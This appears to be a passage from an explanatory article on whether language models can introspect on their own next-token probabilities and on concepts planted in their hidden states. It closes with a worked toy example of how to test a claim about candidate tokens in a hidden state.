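Researchers can check this claim exactly, because the final logits give the true probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They gave each model the beginning of a text and two possible next words, and measured its preference in two ways:

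direct preference = log probability of word 1 − log probability of word 2

stated preference = log probability of answering "1" − log probability of answering "2"

The stated preference was the model's answer when asked which of two words was the better continuation, averaged over both orders of the words. The texts were Wikipedia passages, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words.

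A match between a model's answer and its probabilities isn't enough to show introspection, because the answer would often match another model's probabilities too. Most models, for example, prefer "mat" to "idea" after "The cat sat on the". Song and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, such as the same design trained from a different random start, and found that they did not. The answers contained information about which words were likely, but showed no sign that the model had special access to its own probabilities.

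The models in this test only had to choose between two words, and none had been trained in introspection. Models don't seem to do much better when they state a probability as a number. According to *Don't Ask* (2026), earlier studies found that models mostly state high confidence, and that this confidence matches their own token probabilities only weakly to moderately.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a more positive result. It asked models to predict the first, second or third word of the answer they would give to a question, and concluded that the most advanced models have privileged access to their own behavior. A model could do this by starting to work out the answer and reporting the word it reached. That would be a real ability, but it doesn't require the model to know which other words were almost as likely. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on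 privileged access mixed.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) grouped a model's layer-21 hidden states by the entropy of the next-token distribution. The group averages formed an ordered curve, so the states contain some information about how uncertain the prediction is. However, pushing states along this curve barely changed the output's entropy.

### Reporting a planted concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection more directly by adding a vector for a concept to a Claude model's hidden states and asking the model whether it noticed anything. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), the model sometimes reported something unusual, occasionally named the concept, and gave no false alarms in 100 runs without an added vector.

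*Verbalizable Representations* repeated the idea with J-lens directions. In the prompt, the researchers told Claude that they might plant a thought in its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. They then added the direction for a word such as "lightning" at every token of the user's message. Across 100 concepts, Claude named the planted word in most trials. The direction had a strong effect only where the reply was due to name the thought, so it didn't simply make Claude write the planted word everywhere.

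So some reports depend on the hidden states in the right way. But the researchers measured the answer just after an opening quotation mark, where the reply had to name something, so this test is better evidence that the model can name a concept than that it can notice an intrusion. When the researchers planted nothing, the most likely continuation of a reply that already claimed to have detected a thought was "elephant". That word also ranked high in the J-lens readout of the prompt, which gave the researchers the idea for the experiment.

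Whether a model notices an injected concept is harder to establish. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could detect that its state is unusual without knowing that anyone had changed it. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when told how prompting differed from injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports probably reflect a general sensitivity to anything odd.

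Ferrara asked eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters whether someone had altered their computation. Over thousands of paired trials, the models did no better than chance, scoring 0.5007 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In two of the models, linear probes detected the change from the same hidden states with 75 and 96 percent accuracy. A model trained specifically to report such changes was right in all 200 of its test trials. The information was therefore present, but the models without this training didn't report it.

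Claude may do better because it is a more capable model, though the experiments also used different interventions and questions. Either way, a planted concept is easy to identify because the researchers choose one word, make its direction strong and ask about it immediately. During ordinary generation, there are several candidates, such as "mat" and "floor", which may be weak and can share most of their representation. Claude might therefore be unable to list them even if it can correctly name "lightning" when that concept is planted.

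### Testing a caption

An invented caption of a familiar type reads, "After 'The capital of France is', the hidden state contains Paris, Lyon and London." It doesn't name a model, layer or method, and it combines several claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Run | Readout | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three words are candidates for the next token | One named model on exactly this text | Final probabilities at "is", with a stated cutoff | None |
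| They are readable in a middle layer | The same run, plus matching prompts about other countries | Scores and ranks from a named lens at a named layer | None |
| They are present at the same time | A single run, without averaging | All three scores at the same layer and position | None |
| Each has its own representation | The same run | The overlap between the three directions | Weaken one word and check that the other two stay the same |
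| The model uses them | Many prompts, chosen before looking at any readouts | The output before and after each change | Change each word's amount, and compare with equally large random changes |

Without the cutoff in the first row, every token in the vocabulary would count as a candidate, including "spoon". The matching prompts in the second row are needed because a lens might rank "London" highly after any sentence about a capital. "Lyon" would also have to be a single token.

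The hardest claim to establish is that a hidden state represents each candidate token separately. Suppose a toy model has only three tokens, and its state has two numbers, one for "connected with France" and one for "capital city". The unembedding row for "Paris" is (1, 1), the row for "Lyon" is (1, 0) and the row for "London" is (0, 1). The state (3, 3) then gives logits of 6, 3 and 3, and probabilities of 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05. All three words receive a probability, although the state represents only two general properties.

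An intervention would show that the state does not hold three separate candidates. To weaken "Lyon", a researcher has to lower the first number. Lowering it from 3 to 1 reduces the probability of "Lyon" only slightly, to 0.04, but "Paris" falls to 0.71 and "London" rises to 0.26. If the candidates were separate, the researcher could change the score of "Lyon" without changing the other two.

A more modest caption could name the model and give the three final probabilities. Writing it would take only one run and no lens, and anyone with access to the model could check it.
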